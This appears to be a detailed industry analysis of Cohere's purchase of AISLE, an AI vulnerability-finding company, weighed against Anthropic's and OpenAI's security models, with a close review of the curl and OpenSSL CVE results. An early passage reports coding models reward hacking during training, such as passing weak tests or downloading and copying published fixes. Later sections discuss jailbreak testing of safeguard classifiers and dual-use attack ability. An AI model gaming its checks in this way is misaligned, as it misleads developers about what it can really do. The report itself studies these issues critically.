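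Ordinary software tests have a similar weakness. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a set used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real repair in a situation the bug report described.

For many known flaws, there is no good way to check a fix. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, found that tests that run the code are often missing or weak for security work. Some researchers instead reward models for patches that resemble the known fix, which can penalise good solutions that look different.

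A model may also cheat. Xiaomi found that its models sometimes downloaded a newer version of the program they were supposed to repair and copied the published fix. This risk is especially high for vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, because their fixes are usually public. Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted traces of the solutions and had a separate AI agent look for remaining loopholes until it found none. Xiaomi kept inspecting the models' work during training in case they found new loopholes.

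*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to think developers can manage the problem. As soon as the model exploits a faulty check during training, the method repairs it, confirming that the new check still accepts valid solutions before using it. In 20 experiments, it cut the rate of cheating from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of unfamiliar tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. These were general programming tasks, so the method may work less well on security flaws, where a bad repair can be harder to notice.

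If AISLE has kept the patches that maintainers rejected, Cohere can use them to test its automatic checks. A check that passes many rejected patches is too weak to use in training. Neither company appears to have said whether AISLE kept them.

### Tying AISLE's system to Cohere's models

With closer integration, AISLE may also lose its freedom to pick the best model for each task. Vijay and colleagues included no Cohere model in their comparison, and Cohere does not appear to have published results for Command inside AISLE's system, so outsiders cannot tell how large the loss would be.

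Training can also make a model dependent on the security system around it. A model trained inside only one system may learn behaviour that works well there but poorly elsewhere. Xiaomi tried to prevent this by training its models in many small, varied versions of the surrounding software. Cohere would have reason to do the same, since it also wants to sell Command to customers who will never use AISLE's tools.

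Cohere now also has a commercial interest in which model its security tools use. AISLE could switch to a better model without losing anything before the sale, but under Cohere, every switch to a competitor's model is an admission that Command is weaker for that task. Cohere could reassure customers by letting them choose the model and publishing how each one performs in the same system.

### The dual-use objection

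A person who finds a flaw can fix it or exploit it. Training a model to defend better can therefore also make it better at attack, which is why researchers call such skills dual-use.

Training with verifiable rewards may make this problem worse, because attacks are often easier to check than repairs. In Xiaomi's security tasks, the model receives a program and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. Xiaomi calls this a foundational offensive skill. It chose the task partly because a public testing project offers tens of thousands of confirmed examples, and because a program can check the result consistently and with little compute. No equally good check exists for whether a repair is sound, as the patches in *CodeMechanic* illustrate. A developer that chooses training tasks because they can be checked reliably could produce a model that is better at breaking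 software than at repairing it.

Defenders need some of an attacker's skill at triggering flaws, because a maintainer is more likely to act on a report that demonstrates the flaw. Cohere could limit this overlap by rewarding the model only for repairs and using separate tools to supply the inputs that trigger each flaw. The model would still get better at recognising vulnerable code, which also helps attackers.

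Cisco faced this choice with Antares, which it describes as dual-use. It kept the strongest model for internal use and released the two smaller ones under terms that forbid offensive operations and unauthorised searches for vulnerabilities. This gives limited protection, because the released 1-billion-parameter model scored almost as well as the withheld one and found a slightly larger share of the vulnerable files. Cisco also can't easily enforce its terms against anyone who runs the model privately. Even so, the company assessed the risk before the release and withheld its strongest model.

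### Command A+ and Cohere's safety framework

Cohere's most open recent release is Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters that can run on a single high-end graphics processor. Cohere published its weights in May 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. Cohere can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded or see how they use them.

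Command A+ is not itself evidence of a serious threat. Cohere built it for business work such as analysing financial documents, and released it five months before announcing the AISLE deal. Cohere's announcement of the model includes no security results and no discussion of misuse by hackers. The objection applies to later models if Cohere trains them on AISLE's problems and releases them on the same terms.

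Cohere has a reasonable case for openness. Frosst argued in the release announcement that people have little influence over AI when a few large companies control it, and Cohere warned that open models increasingly come from China. An open model also lets defenders work without a supplier's permission. Attackers already have alternatives, such as the small model that Xiaomi published with its training software and a selection of training tasks, so withholding one more model would achieve little unless it were clearly better at attack. Cohere would need to measure each model's attack ability against existing ones before release.

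Its safety framework does not require such a measurement. Cohere published version 1.0 in February 2025 and does not appear to have replaced it. The framework covers cyber risk in several places:

- It rates the harm from AI-written malware as high to very high, but the likelihood as low "in enterprise contexts", because businesses usually control how their staff use such tools.
- It treats a model as ready for release if tests reveal no significant regression from earlier models. Cohere calls this its "bright line".
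- It promises to watch for malicious requests where Cohere can see how people use its models. Customers who run them privately have to do their own monitoring.
- It gives the final decision on a release to Cohere's chief scientist.

Open weights undermine the low likelihood rating, since the person who downloads a model may have no employer to supervise them. Cohere acknowledges in the framework that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. The bright line can detect that a model has become less safe on existing tests, but a model that has become far better at finding exploitable flaws could still pass.

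Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks generally set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must investigate further or add safeguards. Cohere's framework has no such threshold for cyber ability. In it, Cohere criticises thresholds for relying on speculative research, with weapons and self-replicating AI as its main examples, and limits itself to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". That was a defensible reason to leave out some dangers in early 2025, but it is harder to apply to cyber ability now that Cohere advertises AISLE's 500 discoveries.

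Cohere does not appear to have replied directly to the dual-use objection since it announced the purchase. In its October statement, the company acknowledged that AI is changing both threats and defences, and concluded that defences must advance just as quickly. Frosst came closer to an answer in an earlier talk, where he said a model should simply follow the instructions of whoever deploys it (Romanska, 2026, *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future*). A business could block hacking functions, while a national security agency might need them to test its own systems.

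This answer works when Cohere knows its customer and can refuse to serve a dangerous one. With open weights, anyone can deploy the model, and one that faithfully follows its deployer's instructions will also follow a criminal's.

AISLE's discoveries could help Cohere close this gap. The company is exploring the use of security problems to evaluate models as well as to improve them, and an evaluation does not change a model's abilities if the results stay out of its training. Before each release, Fort's team could measure how well the model finds and exploits flaws that AISLE has already helped to repair. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its use, and such a test would provide some of the evidence. Cohere could then publish the weights of models that add little to an attacker's abilities and offer stronger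 ones only to customers it has vetted.

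## The case for relying on the strongest general-purpose models

Anthropic and OpenAI, the American developers of the Claude and GPT models, also sell tools that find and fix vulnerabilities. Their products reflect a view that competes with both AISLE's and Cohere's. On this view, finding flaws is mostly reading code and reasoning about it, so a model that improves at both in general also improves at security. The best available model with a fairly simple system around it would then overtake a specialist product built on a weaker model.

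### Why general skill should carry over

To notice that the image program never checks the length of a title, a model has to follow data through the code and see where the programmer's assumption fails. Repairing an ordinary bug takes the same skill. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic credited the security abilities of its Mythos Preview model to strong coding and reasoning. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic later avoided training another general model, Opus 5, directly on attack tasks and called that model's security gains a by-product of broader improvement.

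General models have already beaten specialist ones outside security. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company's models beat specialist protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Stronger models may also need less software around them. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game *Pokémon FireRed* even with extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone. If the same happens in security work, much of what AISLE built to make up for a model's weaknesses will lose its value.

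OpenAI's results test the idea more directly, because the company trains security versions of its general models. GPT-5.6-Cyber is the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with extra security training. The two divided the tests between them in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Test | Better model |
|---|---|
| Turning known flaws into working attacks (ExploitGym) | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
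| Finding zero-days and judging their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding flaws and writing full reports on them | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine with more of its defences switched on (ExploitBench) | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI thinks the security model lost the report-writing test partly because its reports were sometimes shorter. The models differed most in how often they complied with requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of these requests, and Sol completed 1.5%.

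Specialist training had helped the previous generation more consistently. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, against 25.95% for the general GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). This gain supports Cohere's plan to bring security research into model training, but OpenAI already does this and starts from one of the strongest general models.

OpenAI released its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that it is based on GPT-6 Astra. The model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and developed attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). OpenAI is offering it to selected security researchers first.

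### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to release the model generally. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of zero-days, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos Preview could also write working exploits. In Linux, it combined several flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

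Anthropic restricted the model because attackers could use the same skills and the company did not yet have safeguards to reliably block the most dangerous answers. It also expected other developers to catch up soon. Project Glasswing was its attempt to give defenders a head start. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

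By early June, about 50 partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. In October it moved existing members into a wider verification programme with three levels of access. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

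Mythos has become much cheaper. Mythos Preview cost participants $25 per million input tokens once their credits ran out, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8. Vlček had argued for smaller models on the grounds that expensive tokens force defenders to skip the least promising code, and each price cut weakens that argument.

### What the public got with Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its vetted partners, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for risky requests. If a request concerns cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The classifiers also redirect most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. On average, they redirect requests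 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on attack tasks. The company also invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although British government testers made some progress towards one in a short trial.

Fable 5 was a much better model for programmers, but it helped most security teams less than its coding scores suggested. A firm outside the vetted group could pay for Fable 5 and still get Opus 4.8's answers to its security questions. Anthropic set looser limits for Opus 5, which may search source code for flaws but may not write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorised trial attacks on a system).

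OpenAI's customers ran into similar limits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI also responded by vetting defenders, with one level of access to its general models under lighter safeguards and another to its security models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced abilities. The case for using the strongest model is therefore much better for a company that has passed the vetting than for one that has not.

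### Codex Security and Claude Security

OpenAI's Codex Security does much the same job as AISLE's product. A customer connects a code repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history, on the hosting service GitHub. The system then works in four stages, which OpenAI's *Codex Security* sets out:

1. It writes a threat model, a description of where an attacker could get in, which data is sensitive and which parts of the code matter most. The customer can correct this.
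2. It searches the whole repository, or only recent changes, for likely flaws.
3. It tries to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment, to weed out false alarms.
4. It proposes a patch. A person has to review the patch, because the system does not change the customer's code by itself.

OpenAI launched Codex Security in March 2026 and still calls it a research preview, an early version open to customers. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans can use it, so an ordinary software company does not need to join a restricted programme. By June it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had classed over 500,000 as fixed. These numbers cannot be compared with AISLE's roughly 500 CVEs, because a finding in a customer's own code does not have to meet the standard for a CVE number.

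Anthropic offers a similar product, Claude Security, whose scans began running on Mythos 5 in August and now run on Mythos 5.2. Customers on the Enterprise plan receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a customer who receives only patches and findings has little chance to misuse the model. This arrangement avoids much of the access problem and puts Anthropic's strongest security model in direct competition with what Cohere bought.

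AISLE's competitors are building systems too, and neither product is just a model with a short instruction. Codex Security narrows the search, tests suspected flaws and drafts repairs, much as AISLE's system does. OpenAI improved it after the first version, and false alarms fell by more than half during the trial period, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. Early testers also helped the company improve how customers give the system information about their software. The fall in false alarms may support Fort's claim that the system matters, though newer models could also explain it.

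### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most thorough outside check of Anthropic's claims. Epoch AI looked for evidence on two separate abilities, finding flaws and exploiting them.

It combined about 15 exploitation benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the exact lead is uncertain, but other tests also favour Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and no other model succeeded.

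Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws that could still separate the best models, so it counted published vulnerabilities instead. Across 21 notable organisations, the number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it (about 3.6 times as many) in May. However, Anthropic had just given its partners a large budget for searching, and an organisation that searched 3.6 times as much code with an older model might have found just as many flaws. Epoch AI also pointed to signs that earlier models were already good at this work, including Fort's tests and the modest results on curl. It concluded that the practical gain in discovery was unclear and probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

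AISLE sells finding and fixing flaws, and a model that gets better at writing exploits could take over part of that work even if it notices no more flaws. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a model that can write one can discard many of its own false alarms, as AISLE's filtering stages do now. In the earlier example of 10,000 functions, a detector that raised far fewer false alarms did about as well as a second check.

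Repair is harder to judge because Epoch AI's index gives almost no information about who writes the best patches. Most of its benchmarks measure attacks, and the only one that deals explicitly with defence tests models on writing rules for detecting intruders.

The models also appear to have improved at discovery since June. Anthropic now gives scores for the CVE Rediscovery test, which, judging by its name, measures how well a model can find known vulnerabilities again. Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 89.6%. Opus 5.5, a general model, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, slightly more than Mythos 5.1.

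### Where Cohere's models stand

None of the main security comparisons gives a result for a Cohere model. Cisco left Cohere out of its Antares comparison, and Epoch AI mentions no Cohere model in its account of the index. In both coding and security, Anthropic compares Mythos 5.2 and its sister model only with other Claude models and those of OpenAI and Google. There appears to be no independent 2026 measurement of Command A+ on security work, so the size of any gap is unknown.

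A gap is still likely because Cohere built Command A+ for office work on modest hardware. Much larger companies have also fallen far behind on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete a whole attack scenario. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark succeeded in none. Mythos 5.2 has since reached 76.3%.

Cisco's small Antares models showed that size alone does not determine how well a model does security work. Anyone could test Command A+, because its weights are public. ExploitBench would be a good first test, because its full results for most of the other models are already public.

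### How much a good system can make up for

Customers can easily compare Cohere Cyber with Codex Security or Claude Security by scanning the same code with each. If Cohere Cyber relied on a weaker model and missed more flaws or raised more false alarms, it would struggle to justify the results.

AISLE replies that a good system makes up for part of the gap, and simple arithmetic partly supports this. In Fort's OpenSSL test, the cheap GPT-5.4-nano found the flaw in one run out of three. If it really has a one-in-three chance on each run and the runs are independent, five runs would find the flaw about 87% of the time, since 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87. If the model has only a 2% chance per run of finding a subtler flaw, five runs would find it about 10% of the time. Repetition therefore does little for a model that almost never succeeds. Every extra run also adds false alarms for the system to remove.

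Cohere could instead put a stronger outside model inside AISLE's system. Both laboratories let security companies build their models into products, and Cisco has joined both programmes while also training Antares. But Cohere would have to qualify for these programmes, and would then buy its main component from companies that sell competing tools.

The division's best opportunity may be the work that comes after a flaw is found. Anthropic and OpenAI now describe patching as a bottleneck. OpenAI pays outside security researchers to check findings and patches before they reach the maintainers of open-source projects. In the first five days, the researchers and maintainers merged dozens of patches, out of hundreds of issues raised for review. A stronger model produces reports faster than people can deal with them, so a company that maintainers trust to send accurate findings and usable fixes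 still has a service to sell.

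## What the OpenSSL and curl results show

AISLE became known for finding flaws in OpenSSL and curl, two free programs that experts had already examined for decades. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools have also searched curl, so the curl results are the closest thing to a public comparison of the three approaches.

OpenSSL handles encryption for a large share of the world's websites and mail servers. Other programs include it, so one flaw can expose passwords and private messages in many products at once. Curl transfers data over networks. Few people run it directly, but its library, libcurl, is built into phones, cars, games consoles and medical devices. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates that libcurl has about 30 billion installations.

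### AISLE's own count

AISLE says it has found more than 500 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in more than 100 software projects, Brejlová reported in October. ITOps Times put the figure at more than 225 in June, when AISLE launched its one-time code audit. AISLE has also kept a public counter on its website.

| 2026 | CVEs | High or critical | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | more than 225 | – | – |
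| July | 261 | 115 (44%) | 67 |
| September | 381 | 186 (49%) | 105 |
| October | more than 500 | – | more than 100 |

The total nearly doubled between July and mid-October. Almost half of the flaws on the September counter were high or critical. The scores AISLE lists appear to follow CVSS, a common 0-to-10 scale on which "high" begins at 7. Two flaws in rpm, a program that installs software on many Linux systems, scored 7.8.

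The 500 flaws vary widely in how hard they were to find. AISLE reported 38 in OpenEMR, a medical records program, according to GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases*. Hospitals benefit from those repairs, but few programs have been scrutinised as closely as OpenSSL or curl, so finding a flaw in either is better evidence of skill. Curl also assigns its own CVE numbers, so AISLE can't decide which of its curl findings receive one. AISLE is now an authorised numbering organisation, so it may be able to assign numbers to some of its finds in other software.

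### The twelve OpenSSL flaws

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL published a security release that fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had found. OpenSSL rated one of them High, one Moderate and ten Low. The High-rated vulnerability, CVE-2025-15467, is similar to the flaw in the image program. When OpenSSL read certain encrypted messages, it copied a value chosen by the sender into a fixed-size space without checking that it fit. An attacker could use this to crash the program using OpenSSL and might be able to run code.

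This is probably AISLE's best result, because the flaws were in some of the most closely examined code and at least one was serious. But it doesn't show how AISLE compares with Codex Security or Mythos Preview, because both appeared later.

The "twelve out of twelve" figure also depends on how many flaws other researchers reported. If they had reported another twelve in time for the same release, AISLE's share would have fallen to half, even if its own work had been the same.

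### Curl from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026

AISLE began reporting problems in curl in the autumn of 2025. Within a few months, curl had credited AISLE with 24 proposed code changes and five CVEs, according to AISLE's customer story about curl. The curl project started using AISLE's tool in February 2026.

Stenberg received the first Mythos report on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of curl's code and led to one confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). He was supposed to get access to Mythos, but after some trouble with the arrangements a third party ran the scan for him, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Other AI tools had already led to 200 or 300 repairs in the preceding eight to ten months, so many of the easier flaws were gone before Mythos scanned the code, some of them thanks to AISLE.

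The next release, on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl. AISLE found six, the next most successful AI security organisation found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. One of AISLE's six had been in curl since March 2001, making it the oldest vulnerability reported in the program. If a program using libcurl changed the certificate that proves its identity, libcurl might still send the next request over a connection opened with the old certificate.

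In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, because they were worn out. They reopened in August.

On 24 August Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that only three CVEs were waiting for the next release, that Mythos could find nothing more, and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its system on the full codebase. The next day Stenberg posted a new score of "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". The 29 were reports that the curl team had not finished reviewing. Six of AISLE's findings became CVEs in the release of 2 September.

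AISLE found 18 of the 24 CVEs in the curl release of 14 October. On the same day, the curl project published AISLE's audit report, from the project's fifth official audit by outsiders. Stenberg (2026) confirmed in *A curl audit by Aisle* that AISLE had found 35 published curl vulnerabilities over the year, more than any other group or person in the project's history.

| Curl release | All CVEs in curl | Found by AISLE | Curl's severity ratings for AISLE's flaws |
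|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | – | 5 | – |
| 24 June 2026 | 18 | 6 | mostly Low, at least one Medium |
| 2 September 2026 | 9 | 6 | all Low |
| 14 October 2026 | 24 | 18 | at least six Low, apparently none High |

The AISLE column adds up to 35, the figure Stenberg gives. The severity ratings come from the curl project. Its official list, *CVEs*, rates at least four of the six June flaws Low, and Stenberg's notes on that release rate another Medium. The only Medium flaw in September was one of the three that curl knew about before AISLE's scan.

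The problems curl rates Low are fairly minor. In one October case, according to curl's records, a server could set a cookie so long that curl would silently skip all the cookies after it the next time it read its file of saved cookies. A worse flaw let a hostile server turn a download into an upload and collect data left over from an earlier transfer, but only over TFTP, a simple protocol that few people use today.

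### The two figures of 24

AISLE and Cohere both use the number 24, but for different things. Cohere's 24 is the number of CVEs in the October release. AISLE found 18 of them, and other people found the remaining six. The press release *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs* (2026) uses the same count, since 18 is 75% of 24.

AISLE's blog post "One AISLE curl Audit Produced 24 CVEs. 18 Ship Today" attributes all 24 to AISLE. The total probably combines the 18 from October with the six from September, which came from a full scan that AISLE had started only seven weeks before the post appeared. The numbers add up, but that doesn't prove it. AISLE's customer story says Stenberg asked for the audit after the August result, and credits it with only the 18. The other six could therefore be flaws that curl had confirmed but not yet published.

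Anyone quoting these results can avoid the problem by using two figures both sides accept, which are 18 of the 24 CVEs in the October release and 35 published CVEs over about a year.

The number 29 also refers to two different counts. In its customer story, AISLE adds the 24 code changes and five CVEs of late 2025 to get "29 valid findings". By coincidence, there were also 29 reports in August.

### The August zeros and the September flaw

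The zero results for Mythos and Codex Security are from 24 August and don't cover the October release, in which Anthropic's tools found the most serious flaw.

Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that flaw on 15 September, using the company's new OSS Scanner service, which searches important open-source projects for flaws. A victim has to upload a file to a hostile server, which pauses and then cancels the upload. Curl frees the memory it used for the transfer but keeps a pointer to it. That memory can later hold data from the server, and curl may then run code the attacker chose.

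Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and his other autumn posts, called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, although he thought a successful attack unlikely. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with, and the victim's memory has to be precisely arranged. Most attempts would crash curl. The security team still confirmed the report within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two other High-severity flaws since 2021.

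The flaw must have been in the copies people were already using, because otherwise there would have been no reason to hurry. AISLE had scanned the full codebase three weeks earlier and apparently did not report the flaw. AISLE had found many minor flaws after Mythos found none, and Anthropic had now found a serious one that AISLE had missed.

AISLE's August result is still good evidence for its system. Fort points out that Stenberg had published the other tools' zeros before AISLE began, so AISLE could not choose a flattering baseline afterwards. AISLE also had a harder task, because it searched code that several strong tools had just checked. But the zeros only mean that those tools had nothing left to report, since curl had already fixed what they found earlier. A company that runs many scans can also choose which ones to write about, and AISLE might not have published the August scan if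 it had found nothing.

The score also doesn't compare a system with a model. AISLE has not published which models found the curl flaws, so the August contest could have been between two systems running on similar models.

Fort's tests of small models with nano-analyzer don't show whether those models could have found the curl flaws, because the tool looks only for memory-handling errors. By late November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg counted only 14 that a language with built-in memory protection would most likely have prevented. The other 67 were mostly logic errors, such as the certificate mix-up.

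### How many of the reports were right

Curl reviewed two large batches of reports, so their accuracy can be compared. The first is AISLE's batch from August, and the only full breakdown of it comes from AISLE's customer story. OSS Scanner sent the second on 5 November, after curl had enrolled in the service.

| | AISLE, August | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 29 | 45 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 6 (21%) | 5 (11%) |
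| Ordinary bugs | 22 (76%) | 36 (80%) |
| Neither | 1 (3%) | 4 (9%) |

AISLE had one false alarm in 29 reports, which is consistent with its claim that fewer than 5% of its findings are wrong. One of the scanner's four false alarms came with a suggested fix that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. Most of the reports in both batches described real bugs that curl's maintainers did not consider security problems.

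AISLE did better on every measure, but the two results are only roughly comparable. Between the two reviews, curl raised its threshold for classing a flaw as a Low vulnerability, so some of AISLE's six might have failed in November. The scanner also examined curl after the October release had fixed another 24 flaws. The figure of 29 may not cover all of AISLE's reports, because Stenberg posted it on 25 August and AISLE filed three of its six successful reports on the 26th and 27th. AISLE may have sent the whole list informally first, or some reports may have been additional to the 29.

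OSS Scanner labelled all 45 of its findings as vulnerabilities, which Stenberg called "way too eager", but he judged the reports to be of high quality. His view of AI-written reports in general has changed since curl ended its bug bounty. Invented flaws had almost disappeared by the spring of 2026, and the harder problem now is the large number of reports that are mostly correct. Every vulnerability report curl received in the months before late October involved AI in some way.

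This weakens one of AISLE's selling points, its low rate of false alarms. That set the company apart when most AI reports were worthless, but it matters less when competing tools are usually right too and maintainers run short of time even for accurate reports.

### The people behind the findings

Stenberg has praised AISLE more warmly than he has any other security organisation. He wrote that curl had "nothing but positive experiences" with the company, and that its accurate findings had helped the project fix more vulnerabilities, and fix them faster, than ever before. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, saw a similar pattern in his own project. He replied to Stenberg in August, "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow".

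Neither man works for AISLE, and both see reports from many competing tools, so their opinions count for more than the company's own statistics. Stenberg has also praised work from outside AISLE, calling Tong's report on the September flaw and the test setup that came with it "awesome".

He also credited the company's "team of skilled humans". Several AISLE engineers had spent a lot of time on curl over the year, and AISLE employees had written several dozen changes to its code. The official credits name Fort as the reporter of all six September flaws, and Joshua Rogers, another AISLE researcher, as the finder of at least six of the October ones.

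Stenberg's account suggests that AISLE's staff did much of the work on curl, although the company calls its system autonomous. This matters for Cohere because Fort is moving into model research. If the results depended on Fort and Rogers choosing where to look, weeding out weak findings and discussing the rest with the maintainers, a customer who buys the software will not get the same results.

curl's credits name Stenberg as the developer of the fix for five of those six October flaws, and Rogers for the sixth. In June, fixes generated by AISLE's platform had repaired three of its six flaws. The credits don't measure how good AISLE's patches were, because Stenberg may have preferred to write his own in October or improved on ones that AISLE sent. But they suggest that an overworked maintainer still did much of the repair.

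### Why CVE counts are a poor measure

Counting CVEs weights the cookie problem and Tong's discovery equally, so AISLE easily beat Anthropic in October by this measure. But a user who could get fixes for only one company's findings might well have chosen Anthropic's.

The CVE count also depends on each project's rules. Curl's maintainers considered no longer issuing CVEs for Low-severity flaws, but under the CVE programme a reporter can appeal, and someone else may then assign one. The maintainers decided to be stricter instead, so a tool that finds the same flaws next year could be credited with fewer CVEs.

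Many of the flaws that AI tools now find would rarely affect anyone. According to Stenberg, the tools try strange combinations of curl's hundreds of options until something unexpected happens, often in a sequence that no real program would use. He wrote that "we save no users" by giving such problems CVE numbers. In June SecurityWeek noted that there had been no public reports of successful attacks on users through any curl flaw. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, and fixing a flaw early is the surest way to prevent its exploitation, but the number of CVEs is a poor measure of the harm prevented.

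Some users who want a fix can't easily install it. Shortly before the September release, a large American power infrastructure company asked Stenberg to update a vulnerable copy of libcurl that its scanner had found on a Windows computer. He couldn't help, because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

Counts for a single release can mislead too. AISLE found 75% of the October CVEs, but its 30 published CVEs from the 2026 releases are 37% of the 81 that curl had confirmed by late November, which is still a large share for one small company. AISLE may also have found a few of the later flaws, which would raise its share slightly.

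Nobody knows how many flaws are left. Ten days after the release that followed AISLE's audit, curl had thirteen newly confirmed vulnerabilities and was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. The audit had removed many flaws but far from all of them. It also hadn't eased the maintainers' workload. That week they decided to handle Low and Medium reports in public from then on, hoping that outsiders would share the work.

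### The Berkeley ranking

The University of California, Berkeley, ranked AISLE ahead of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at finding vulnerabilities, according to an earlier Lupa.cz headline that Brejlová's article links to. ITOps Times reported that AISLE came first in three of the ranking's categories. Brejlová doesn't explain what Berkeley counted or how.

The strength of Berkeley's ranking as evidence depends on its method. If Berkeley counted published CVEs by credited organisation, the ranking repeats AISLE's discovery record, with the same weaknesses. It would also undercount Anthropic, since people who find flaws with Claude often work elsewhere and receive the credit themselves. If Berkeley ran each tool on the same code, the ranking would be much better evidence. The placings date from June or earlier, before OSS Scanner's work on curl and the newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.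 Until the method is clear, the ranking adds little to what curl's and OpenSSL's maintainers have confirmed.

### A fair test on Cohere's models

None of these results came from AISLE's system running on a Cohere model, as far as either company has said. A test would have to vary the system and the model separately. The numbers in this example are invented, and each is the number of confirmed vulnerabilities found in the same code:

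| | Frontier model | Cohere's Command |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE's system | 20 | 12 |
| A simple public system | 10 | 3 |

Here, replacing the simple system with AISLE's adds 10 discoveries with the frontier model and 9 with Command. Replacing Command with the frontier model adds 8 discoveries in AISLE's system and 7 in the simple one. AISLE would be right that the system matters, but a customer who could use only Command would still find 8 fewer of the 20 flaws.

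The curl contest broke most of the conditions for such a test. Each combination would need:

- the same version of the code, so that no tool searches what another has already cleaned up;
- the same budget in money and time, and several runs;
- no help from people before the findings go out, or a record of the hours they spent;
- judges who don't know which tool sent which report, and who record severity, false alarms and whether the suggested patch works.

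If the tools work independently, the overlap between their findings also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws they all missed. Suppose one tool finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The second tool found a quarter of the flaws that the first one did, so it probably found about a quarter of all the flaws, which would make the total about 60. Together the two tools found 30, or half. The real total would probably be higher, because flaws that are easy for one tool to find tend to be easy for the other.

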